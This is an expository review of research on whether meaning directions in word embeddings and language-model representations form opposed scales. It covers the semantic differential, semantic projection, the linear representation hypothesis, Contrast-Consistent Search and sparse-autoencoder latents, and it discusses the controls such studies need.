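Testing whether the two ends of a direction have contrary meanings requires evidence from outside the model, such as people's judgments. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as *kind* and *cruel*. Researchers can check whether a model's vectors give the words the same order. These ratings also cover words in the middle of the scale, which a comparison between two groups leaves out.

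### The semantic differential

The standard method is the semantic differential, described in *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957). A person rates a concept such as *father* on seven-step scales like happy to sad, hard to soft, and slow to fast. The three steps on each side of the middle stand for "slightly", "quite" and "extremely". The middle step can mean either "neither X nor Y" or "equally X and Y".

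Osgood pictured each meaning as a point in a space and each scale as a straight line through the origin. Each scale is thus an opposed dimension, but with seven values instead of two. He also assumed that the two poles evoke "reciprocally antagonistic" reactions in the mind. As evidence, he cited his 1948 experiment, in which people who had to connect the same stimulus with words of opposite meaning responded more slowly, and failed to respond more often, than people given words of similar meaning.

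The scales overlapped heavily. In a 1946 study of social stereotypes, ratings on fair–unfair, kind–cruel, valuable–worthless and honest–dishonest all correlated with one another at 0.90 or higher, whereas strong–weak was independent of them. Osgood therefore used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many scales. Across many studies and countries, psychologists have found the same three: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches them to three dimensions from theories of emotion, which are valence (pleasant or unpleasant), dominance (in control or submissive) and arousal (excited or calm).

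These dimensions describe connotation, which is a different part of meaning from the components in a kinship grid. People could give *uncle* and *aunt* the same ratings for goodness, strength and activity, even though the words differ in the sex they specify.

The ratings are also not a neutral benchmark, because the format produces opposed dimensions whether or not people think in them. A person who finds a parent both kind and cruel can make only one mark, and the middle step doesn't distinguish "both" from "neither". *Development and Application of a New Approach to Testing the Bipolarity* (Cogliser and Schriesheim, 1994) tested ten pairs from a questionnaire on which people describe their least preferred coworker, and found that nine departed significantly from bipolarity. That was a single questionnaire with 63 participants, but it suggests that one shouldn't take the opposition for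 granted even in people.

The independence of the three dimensions was also in doubt. In a thesis on the method, Darnell argued that scales that aren't evaluative in general can still be evaluative for particular concepts. For a knife, for example, *sharp* and *dull* are close to *good* and *bad*. To test this, Darnell asked people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of 20 concepts on 75 scales.

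### Semantic projection

The same idea carries over to word vectors quite directly. *The POLAR Framework* (2020), which uses pairs of opposites to interpret existing word embeddings, cites the semantic differential as its model. To build a scale, one subtracts the vector for one pole from the vector for the other. An item's score is then its position along the difference vector d:

score(x) = x · d / |d|.

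Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, ran the first large test, using GloVe vectors. For size, they took three words for each end (*large*, *big*, *huge* and *small*, *little*, *tiny*), subtracted each small word from each large word, and averaged the nine differences. They did the same for 16 other features, such as danger, cost and gender, and scored items from nine categories, including animals, clothing, cities and first names. They excluded combinations of category and feature that make no sense, such as the temperature of a first name, and a few on which the raters barely agreed. About 25 people rated the items in each of the remaining 52 combinations.

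The median correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among raters. Correlations varied widely: the highest was 0.94 for first names by gender, but the correlation was −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by location (indoors or outdoors).

The high correlation for first names is weaker evidence than it appears. The list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and only 10 unisex ones, so two well-separated clusters could produce a high correlation almost by themselves. A better test is whether the vectors also order the items in the middle. Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 31 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement among the raters also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66, and the two declines were statistically indistinguishable.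 So the vectors seem to record degrees of size or danger, not just which items are at the extremes.

A direction can correlate poorly with human ratings even when the vectors contain the information. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) used the same ratings and measured how often a direction put two items in the right order, which happens half the time by chance. Directions built from antonyms were right 64 per cent of the time on average, but only 46 per cent for the speed of sports and the cost of US states. Adjusting each direction using the human ratings for some of the items raised the average on the other items to 80 per cent. The gain was about 27 points in the fifth of cases where the antonyms had done worst, and under 2 points where they had done best. The vectors may therefore contain a cost dimension that the words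 *expensive* and *cheap* locate poorly.

Directions found from the human ratings alone, without the antonyms, scored only 54 per cent. GloVe vectors have 300 coordinates and each category has at most 50 items, so there is nearly always some direction that fits the ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings, so that each item had another item's score, and still found a perfect fit every time. A good fit is therefore evidence only if it holds on items that weren't used to find the direction.

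### What the second pole contributes

Grand and colleagues also repeated the test with only one end of each scale. When they scored items against *large*, *big* and *huge* without subtracting the words for small, the median correlation with the ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18. With only the words for the lesser end, it fell to 0.

It is tempting to conclude that the vectors represent size as an opposition. But consider how antonyms are arranged. People write "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", so the two adjectives have nearly the same neighbours. As *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains, standard embeddings therefore put them close together. If u is what the vectors for *large* and *small* share, and v is half the difference between them, then

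large = u + v and small = u − v.

For an item x, the scores before any rescaling are

- x · large = x · u + x · v
- x · small = x · u − x · v
- x · (large − small) = 2 (x · v).

The shared part drops out only in the last line. If x · v matches the human ratings perfectly, but x · u is unrelated to size and has twice the standard deviation across items, the score against *large* alone correlates with the ratings at only 1/√5, or about 0.45. The correlation is low because x · u adds noise to the score, even though x contains all the information about size.

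Part of u may be unrelated to size. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) subtract the antonym because almost all embeddings share a large common component, which the subtraction cancels. If this is the only reason subtraction helps, subtracting the average vector of all words from *large* should work about as well as subtracting *small*. This comparison would be a useful control and easy to run.

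Bux and colleagues' study suggests that the choice of antonyms matters. They ranked plain grey 3D objects along directions such as elegant–messy in six models that handle both text and images. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.36 for antonym pairs that describe the impression a shape makes and 0.44 for geometric pairs such as tall–short. For pairs with no plausible connection to a grey object, such as loud–quiet, it was 0.14. These correlations measure agreement between models. They had no human ratings, so they couldn't test whether the models agree with people.

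Even if the antonym contributes something specific, the two poles may not be opposite directions. If largeness and smallness were perpendicular one-sided features, largeness would separate elephants from dogs but not dogs from ants, and smallness would do the reverse. Only the difference between the two features would rank all three animals, so removing either pole would again lower the correlation with human ratings. Semantic projection can't rule this out, because it discards how far each item lies from the line between the poles.

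### Do antonym differences have anything in common?

If size is a single dimension, *large* − *small* should point in much the same direction as *huge* − *tiny*. Grand and colleagues compared each of the nine difference vectors for a scale with the average of the other eight, and found a mean cosine of 0.533. The mean cosine between different scales was 0.095.

This looks like good evidence for a shared direction, but most of the 0.533 could come from the way the nine differences overlap. They use only six words, so *large* − *small* shares a word with four of the others. Call the six words p₁, p₂, p₃ and n₁, n₂, n₃, and suppose that their vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so that there is no common direction for size at all. The other eight differences then add up to

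2p₁ + 3p₂ + 3p₃ − 2n₁ − 3n₂ − 3n₃,

and the cosine between this and p₁ − n₁ is 4/√88, or 0.43. Pairs that have no words in common would give a fairer test.

In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) tested more broadly whether the differences between antonyms are recognisable as a class, whatever the words are about. He used a large collection of antonym and synonym pairs in five sets of embeddings, from word2vec to two recent OpenAI models, and trained classifiers to distinguish antonyms from synonyms by the difference between the two words' vectors. When no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, a linear classifier was right 47 to 52 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, was right roughly 64 to 85 per cent of the time.

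There is therefore no single direction for "being opposites", which is consistent with componential analysis. *Hot* and *cold* differ in temperature and *rich* and *poor* in wealth, so the two differences should point in different directions. The order within a pair is also arbitrary. If *hot* − *cold* belongs to the class, so does *cold* − *hot*, and any flat boundary through the origin puts the two on opposite sides. The linear classifier was therefore certain to do badly unless the collection listed one kind of word first. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) avoids the problem by sorting a model's vocabulary into 40 clusters of related words and computing a separate axis from the antonyms within each cluster.

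Luisto's main finding comes from two-dimensional maps of the difference vectors, made with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The pairs formed a curved band that he calls a "swirl". Antonyms occupied a different part of it from synonyms, and both were mostly separate from control pairs that he had made by shuffling the words. The pattern appeared in all five sets of embeddings and under various UMAP settings. For most of the embeddings, though, it became much more diffuse without the shuffled pairs, and it disappeared under other projection methods.

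A classifier that used the maps reached 97 per cent at best, but the algorithm had used the test pairs to draw the maps, so the figure isn't comparable with ordinary results. Luisto offers no hypothesis about what causes the swirl. It disappeared when he compared the difference vectors by angle instead of by distance. Angles don't depend on length, so the lengths of the vectors may partly explain the swirl.

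### The same scales in large language models

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) extends the comparison to the embedding matrices of current language models, which contain each token's vector before the first layer processes it. The main results are for Google's open Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The paper reports similar but somewhat weaker patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

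The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that were single tokens and 28 scales that were sufficiently distinct. For each scale, they chose ten antonym pairs, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, normalized the differences to the same length, and averaged them. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and this average.

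The scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations among the scales matched even better. For example, people who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the correlations between pairs of scales in the model's scores correlated at 0.82 with those in the survey. The cosines between the scales' directions correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but a large share were between 0.1 and 0.3.

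Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few perpendicular dimensions that account for as much of the variation as possible. Three components held between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance in the models' scores. If the scales had been unrelated, three would have held about 11 per cent. The first component was evaluation, as in the survey, but the second was different:

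| Component | Human ratings | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| first | good–bad, healthy–sick | good–bad |
| second | power: *sword* and *army* against *lazy* and *soft* | vibrancy: *spicy* and *fiery* against *plain* and *slow* |
| third | activity: *tornado* and *puppies* against *chair* and *box* | roughly activity: *rapid* and *danger* against *calm* and *slow* |

The structure is similar to Osgood's, but potency does not appear in its usual position, and the three components explain only about half of the variance.

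In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found that most of this also holds in hidden states. They gave Llama models short prompts about each of 360 words, averaged the hidden states from a middle layer, and built 32 scales from antonyms in the same way. Correlations with the human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The first three components of the 32 directions explained more than 45 per cent of their variance in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 9 per cent for perpendicular directions. The second and third components again did not individually match those from the human ratings, but the three together spanned a similar subspace.

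The broadest dimensions overlap much less. *Emo-H2A* (2026) built directions for valence, arousal and dominance from the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. With English pole words, the absolute cosine between any two of these directions was at most 0.2 in both a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. With Chinese pole words, the Qwen directions correlated with human ratings at 0.82 for valence, 0.80 for arousal and 0.70 for dominance. The test used words for which one of the three dimensions was especially salient, which probably raised the correlations.

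Speakers of different languages may not share all three dimensions equally. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fitted directions to ratings separately in several languages and compared them in a multilingual embedding space. Valence was largely the same across the languages, but arousal differed. For example, arousal may be more closely related to bodily threat in Polish and to external stimulation in English. Differences between the text collections could also explain this result.

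### Moving a word along one scale

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether a model uses these directions when it answers a question, which correlations can't show. They shifted the vector for a word such as *winter* towards *beautiful* by 35 per cent of its length, then restored its original length. They asked the model whether it associated *winter* more with *kind* or with *cruel*, and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the shift. To reduce noise, they averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the two options.

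Shifting a word toward "beautiful" also tended to shift it toward "kind", and such side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scales' directions was higher. In the smallest model, shifting a word along one scale moved it by about 10 percentage points, on average, on the most closely aligned scales. The relationship also held in the larger models, and when Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted hidden states in both directions along each scale. All the effects, intended and unintended, were about ten times smaller in their 70-billion-parameter model than in their 3-billion-parameter one.

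Geometry predicts this pattern if the model judges kindness by a word's position along the kind–cruel direction. Moving a vector a distance c along one direction moves it c times the cosine of the angle between them along another. With a shift of 0.35 and a cosine of 0.3, the word moves about 0.1 towards *kind*. The model's answers shifted as predicted, which means that the directions affect its judgments and aren't only a convenient summary of its vectors.

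The experiments give weaker evidence on whether the two poles are opposites. The model had to choose between *kind* and *cruel*, and Kozlowski and Boutyline rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, so any increase in one was a decrease in the other. They also reversed the sign of the negative shifts and averaged them with the positive ones. A direction that worked well towards *kind* and hardly at all towards *cruel* could have given the same average as one that worked equally well both ways.

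With that reservation, the scales behave much like opposed dimensions, in that words people place between two opposites tend to lie between them in the model as well. But the scales are graded, and they overlap. Componential analysis requires features that vary independently, so that [+male] can change to [−male] without affecting [+adult], whereas changing a word's position on the *beautiful* scale also changes its position on the *kind* scale.

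Overlap between directions is a different failure from interaction between features, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The vector w measures interaction, and none of these studies estimated it. The equation x = b + Σ aₖvₖ can hold exactly even if the directions vₖ are far from perpendicular. The overlap may also come from how researchers build the directions. Cruel things are nearly always bad, so it is hard to find ten antonym pairs that vary kindness and hold goodness constant. The kind–cruel vector then includes some of the good–bad direction, just as a gender vector can include age. If so, evaluation and a few other broad dimensions could be independent of one another, and the 28 scales would be mixtures of them. The small cosines in *Emo-H2A* fit this explanation.

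Kozlowski and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap between the scales by whitening, a method from Kiho Park and colleagues that rescales the space so that the token vectors spread equally in every direction. This made the scales more independent but lowered their average correlation with the human ratings by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlap is part of the meaning, since people's own ratings overlap in the same way. This seems plausible, but whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary. If those directions contain mostly noise, magnifying them would also lower the correlations.

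## Directions computed from contrasting pairs of texts

Researchers use difference vectors to build antonym scales such as *kind*–*cruel*, and also compute them from many other kinds of contrast pair. The method now has a precise theory, which defines a concept as having two values. One version of the method needs no labels, and its training objective forces the two sides of each pair apart. Much of the opposition in the results is therefore built into the method. Evidence can still show whether different pairs give similar directions, how many directions the pairs contain, and where items outside the pairs lie.

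### Concepts as counterfactual pairs

The current formal account comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from the last step of the model's computation, where the model represents the text so far as a final hidden state λ. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)).

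A concept W is a variable with the values 0 and 1, which depends on the context and affects the next word. For the concept male⇒female, the value 0 gives *king* or *man* and the value 1 gives *queen* or *woman*. These pairs are counterfactual in that each member is the word that would have appeared if W had been different and everything else the same. Park and colleagues say that W has a linear representation among the output vectors if a single vector v satisfies

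γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αv, with α > 0,

for every pair of words Y(0) and Y(1). The number α may differ from pair to pair. *Queen* − *king* must therefore point the same way as *woman* − *man*, but it needn't be equally long. This is weaker than the parallelogram of word-vector arithmetic, because it allows an interaction vector w as long as w lies along v and only stretches or shrinks the contrast.

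The definition has a useful consequence. Dividing the probability of *queen* by that of *king* cancels everything the two have in common, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = αλ · v.

One direction thus determines the choice within every pair, but the theorem covers only that choice. For the pair *king* and *queen*, the calculation includes only those two words, not *monarch*, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

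A second definition covers pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two contexts must give W different probabilities without changing the probabilities of any concept that can vary independently of W. If every such pair differs along the same direction, adding that direction to a hidden state makes *queen* more likely relative to *king* without affecting, say, the choice between English and French. This independence is part of the definition. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if all four combinations exist, as with *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. English⇒French and English⇒Russian aren't causally separable, because they cannot vary independently.

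### Which angles count

Two directions can be perpendicular or nearly opposite depending on how we measure angles, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which measure to use at the final layer. For example, the output vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If we multiply the second coordinate of every output vector by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every hidden state by 10, the dot products λ · γ between hidden states and output vectors stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the two output vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we use 100 instead of 10, their cosine is −0.98, so they are nearly opposite.

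Only exactly parallel and exactly opposite vectors keep the same cosine under every change of this kind. This is a problem for the test with neutral items, because a measured cosine of −0.8 could result from the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point by describing the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

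Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requiring that causally separable concepts be perpendicular. An inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that meets this requirement is a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that a random word's position on one concept tells us nothing about its position on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then use

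⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) records how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. This is the whitening that Kozlowski and colleagues borrowed for their antonym scales. The theory leaves one free number for each dimension, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Under any causal inner product, though, the direction from pairs of words also serves as the direction for contexts. That matters in practice, because pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept are hard to find.

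### Results for 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the account on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They used 27 concepts, each represented by between 4 and 63 pairs of words. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which excluded *princess*. The concepts are binary only in that their words come in pairs, and few are oppositions in the linguist's sense. Male⇒female (11 pairs), small⇒big (20) and adjectives with and without *un-* (5) qualify, but the list also includes country⇒capital, noun⇒plural, English⇒French and thing⇒color (for example, *ant* and *black*).

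For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference lay along it. They then made the same measurement for 100,000 random pairs of words. The real pairs were clearly more aligned than the random ones for 26 of the concepts, all except thing⇒part (*bus* and *seats*). This is strong evidence that a contrast such as male–female has a single direction across many words, and the exception shows that the test can give a negative result.

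Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters. Surprisingly, the ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, though not in Google's Gemma-2B.

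None of the tests included neutral words by design, but one example contains some. Park and colleagues added increasing amounts of the male⇒female direction to the hidden state for "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" and listed the five most likely next words. Initially, *king* ranked first and *monarch* second. After two steps, *monarch* was still second, but *queen* had joined the list and *king* had dropped off it. After three, *queen* ranked above *monarch*. The log odds between any two words change at a constant rate as the shift grows, so *monarch* must lie between *king* and *queen* along this direction.

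An opposed dimension predicts this result. If femaleness were a one-sided feature, *king* and *monarch* should have the same position on it, and the odds between them shouldn't change. However, the evidence is from one word in one prompt, and *monarch* could still lie well off the line between *king* and *queen*.

### What later work changed

The first complaint about the 2023 account was that its method works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can mark, which excludes truthfulness (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025). A pair can also illustrate several concepts at once. For example, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that *king* and *queen* also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over many pairs removes most of this ambiguity, since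 *man* and *woman* share neither of those differences, but averaging over only five pairs of adjectives with *un-* removes much less.

Many concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) therefore extended their earlier formalism, which required a contrast, to one-sided features. Two-valued contrasts are now a special case of the theory. The theory represents each one-sided feature as a vector and a category with several members as a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by category.

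Researchers still use the binary definition where it fits. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it for binary attributes, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to contrasts between languages. Jiang (2024) proves that hidden concepts have linear representations in a mathematical model of next-token prediction, but assumes that the concepts are binary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the counterfactual account as one of several versions of the hypothesis, and notes that it doesn't naturally extend to features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious counterfactual.

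A more damaging objection is that whitening may itself make the categories perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the later paper's analysis with five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects. These came out perpendicular in the same way as the animal categories. Real categories did too when the output vectors were random numbers from an untrained model. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in roughly opposite directions.

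The explanation is mostly high-dimensional geometry. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy of concepts would satisfy the theorems. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random vectors in n dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. Their cosines typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening also magnifies the small differences that keep two vectors from being exact opposites, as in the coordinate example above.

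So a cosine near zero after whitening is poor evidence that two features are independent, and it can't rule out that two poles are opposed. Random output vectors would not explain the agreement among pairs, though, because they would not make *queen* − *king* tend to align with a direction computed from the other ten pairs.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Truth has no single-token pairs, but the right and wrong answers to any yes-no question form a contrasting pair. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used these pairs to look for a truth direction without labels for which answers were right, a method they called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

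For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the hidden states x⁺ and x⁻. They then subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each x⁺ and the average of all the "No" states from each x⁻. Without this step, the last word alone would separate the two sides perfectly. Finally, they train a probe, a small classifier that converts the position along a direction θ into a probability p that the text is true. For each question, training minimises

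[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second, the confidence loss, penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero.

The CCS objective builds in the opposition between the two texts. If the probe has no constant term, the consistency loss is zero exactly when θ · x⁺ = −θ · x⁻, which puts the texts at equal distances on either side of zero. The confidence loss then pushes them away from zero. A model might well represent "true" and "false" as separate properties, or have a third state for questions it can't answer, but CCS would still look for a single direction on which the two answers have opposite scores. Symmetric poles in a CCS probe are therefore almost no evidence about how the model represents truth.

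The CCS probe's accuracy is informative because its training never uses the right answers. Burns and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the questions in each of ten data sets and tested on the rest. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' direct answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 per cent. CCS doesn't identify which end of the line means "true", so the researchers scored each result both ways and kept the better score, which raises the chance level slightly above 50 per cent.

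Properties other than truth can also satisfy the objective. Any property will do if only one answer in each pair has it, and which answer has it varies from pair to pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes the most conspicuous difference between the two sides, their wording, but the next most conspicuous difference may not be what the model knows.

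### How many contrasts a set of pairs contains

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the consistency loss contributes less to a probe's accuracy than the confidence loss. They trained probes on one middle layer of LLaMA-2 with each loss alone and with both together. On statements about which country a city is in, accuracy was 98 per cent with the confidence loss alone, 70 per cent with the consistency loss alone, and 99 per cent with both. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 94, 67 and 93 per cent.

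Contrast consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where the hidden states hardly vary. Suppose that the two members of one pair lie at 5 and −4.8 along some direction, and those of another pair both lie at 0.1 along a different direction. Both sums are 0.2, so the pairs look equally consistent, but only the first pair has members on opposite sides of zero. The confidence loss happens to help because it favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem argue instead for *relative* contrast consistency, which requires the sum of the two positions to be small compared with the positions themselves.

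This idea leads to a formula that one can solve without training. If the members of a pair lie at p and q along a direction, compare the square of their sum with the sum of their squares:

(p + q)² − (p² + q²) = 2pq.

The result is −48 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. It is strongly negative only when the two members lie far out on opposite sides. Starting from the difference p − q gives −2pq, and therefore the same directions. Summing −2pq over all pairs gives each direction a score. The eigenvectors of the corresponding matrix are the perpendicular directions with the most extreme scores, and their eigenvalues are those scores. A second version divides the two quantities instead of subtracting them and gives similar results.

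On the data sets where CCS is reliable, these directions are as accurate as CCS. Their main advantage is that they come with a list of eigenvalues, called a spectrum. If the pairs differ in just one property that the model represents, the first eigenvalue should stand out from the rest. One eigenvalue stands out for the Amazon reviews and two for COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. The spectrum is flatter still for SNLI, which concerns whether one sentence follows from another. On the data sets with flatter spectra, CCS gives different results from one training run to the next.

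In COPA, the strongest contrast for this model was sentiment, even though the two answers to each question were written to differ in plausibility. One question describes a host who served dinner and asks whether the guests were gracious or went hungry. The pleasant answer lies at −2.3 along the first direction and the unpleasant one at 3.2. The second direction predicts the right answer with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

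COPA also has some roughly neutral items. In one, someone presses the gas pedal, and the options are that the car accelerates or that a door opens. These options lie at 0.04 and 0.33. Positions near zero fit a graded scale from unpleasant to pleasant better than two values. But each prompt shows both options, so a position near zero may mean only that neither option is more pleasant than the other. In another item, a man's death is ruled a suicide, and the options are that he left a note or that he had children. These options also lie close to zero, though few readers would call the question neutral.

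A difference vector hides all of this because it averages the differences between the pairs. Even the largest component of those differences may not track the intended feature. When Schouten and Bloem took hidden states at the full stop after each statement about a city, the largest component predicted truth with 51 per cent accuracy, which is about chance, and the second largest with 97 per cent. In a version of the same data with negated statements, they found three perpendicular directions for what look like two binary features, truth and negation. A later section discusses this result.

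Even meaningless pairs give a positive top eigenvalue, because the method picks the best of thousands of directions. Schouten and Bloem do not show the spectrum for randomly paired texts, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller eigenvalues in a set such as SNLI reflect real contrasts.

### What the two sides of an axis consist of

Another way to examine a contrast is to list the SAE latents that are active on each side. An exploratory experiment did this for Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents and ten prompts each for abstract and concrete topics. One abstract prompt began "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is", and one concrete prompt began "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is".

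The abstract and concrete prompts each had several characteristic latents. Those for the abstract prompts included latents for qualifications and for problems, while those for the concrete prompts included latents for composition and for geology. At layer 5, nearly half of the active latents were common to both sides, but by layer 9 the two sets were mostly separate.

The experiment compared five contrasts by their overlap, the number of latents active on both sides divided by the number active on either. The overlap was 0.10 for abstract–concrete, 0.08 for social–nonsocial, and 0.28 to 0.29 for positive–negative and animate–inanimate. If both sides have the same number of active latents, they share about 18 per cent of them at an overlap of 0.10 and about 44 per cent at 0.28.

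The small overlap could come from one-sided features, with a separate cluster of latents for each pole, or from a perfectly opposed dimension, because an ordinary SAE needs separate latents for the two poles of such a dimension. Distinguishing these cases would require checking whether the latents on one side point away from those on the other. The overlap also ignores how active a latent is, so a latent that is weak on one side and strong on the other counts as fully shared.

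The overlap of 0.10 suggests badly matched prompts more than a privileged abstract–concrete axis, though it was taken as a sign of the latter. Immigration and limestone differ in topic as well as in abstractness, and each topic activates its own latents. With well-matched contrast pairs, most latents should be active on both sides. Two arbitrary topics might well overlap just as little, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

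### Controls for contrast-pair studies

A difference vector can separate two groups of points even when the split between them is random. If we split 2n random points in d dimensions, with independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, into two groups of n, the distance between the group means is about √(2d/n). With ten points in each group and 1,000 dimensions, that is 14 standard deviations. A plot of the points along the difference vector would show two widely separated clusters, but new points split the same way would overlap completely. The coordinates of real hidden states aren't independent, which makes the effect smaller, but it is still a risk with small sets of prompts in large models.

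Testing a direction on pairs that weren't used to find it removes this illusion, and repeating the analysis with shuffled labels or random pairs shows how large the illusion would have been. Researchers still need neutral items to distinguish an opposed dimension from a one-sided feature.

| Study | Held-out items | Random comparison | Neutral items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 27 concepts | each pair in turn | 100,000 random word pairs | none by design |
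| Burns and colleagues | 40 per cent of questions | none in the main results | none |
| Schouten and Bloem | yes | none for the spectra | none by design |
| SAE latents in Gemma 3 270M | none | none | none |

The two studies with the best controls therefore support the claim that many pairs share a line. The evidence about what lies between the poles comes from *monarch* and a gas pedal, neither of which was included to test this. Neutral items would be easy to add to these designs. For male⇒female, one could compare *monarch*, *parent*, *sibling* and *child* with their corresponding gendered pairs, measuring both their position along the line and their distance from it.

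Even a fully controlled study tests only the contrasts that somebody thought of. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) argue that contrastive prompts and labels bias the search towards predefined features that are easy to annotate. They instead look for directions that must change for a model to behave differently, assuming that each change in behaviour involves only a few such directions. In data with known causes, their method recovered those causes without labels.

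## Features found without labels, and whether their two sides are opposites

An SAE finds features without anyone choosing a contrast in advance. But an ordinary SAE's activations are never negative, so if a language model represents male and female as opposite ends of one dimension, the SAE can't capture both ends with one latent. Two groups of researchers have trained SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative, and they reached quite different conclusions about whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings.

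### Why an ordinary SAE splits an opposed dimension

An SAE rebuilds a hidden state x as

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where b is a fixed starting point, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, scaled to length 1, and zᵢ ≥ 0 is its activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero.

Suppose neutral words lie at c, male words at c + v and female words at c − v, where v has length 1. If b = c and a latent points along v, the latent must have an activation of 1 for male words and −1 for female words. The nearest permitted value to −1 is 0, so the SAE would reconstruct every female word as a neutral one.

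The SAE can solve this by adding another latent that points along −v. It could also keep a single latent and move the starting point to the female pole, b = c − v. The activation is then 0 for female words, 1 for neutral words and 2 for male words. Both solutions reconstruct every word perfectly, so which one the SAE learns depends on the penalty.

If the penalty is proportional to the average activation, and 5 per cent of words are male, 5 per cent are female and the rest are neutral, then the average with two latents is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. With one latent, shifted so that its activation is 0 at one pole, 1 for neutral words and 2 at the other pole, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1, ten times as high. One latent has the lower penalty only if one of the poles accounts for more than half of all words.

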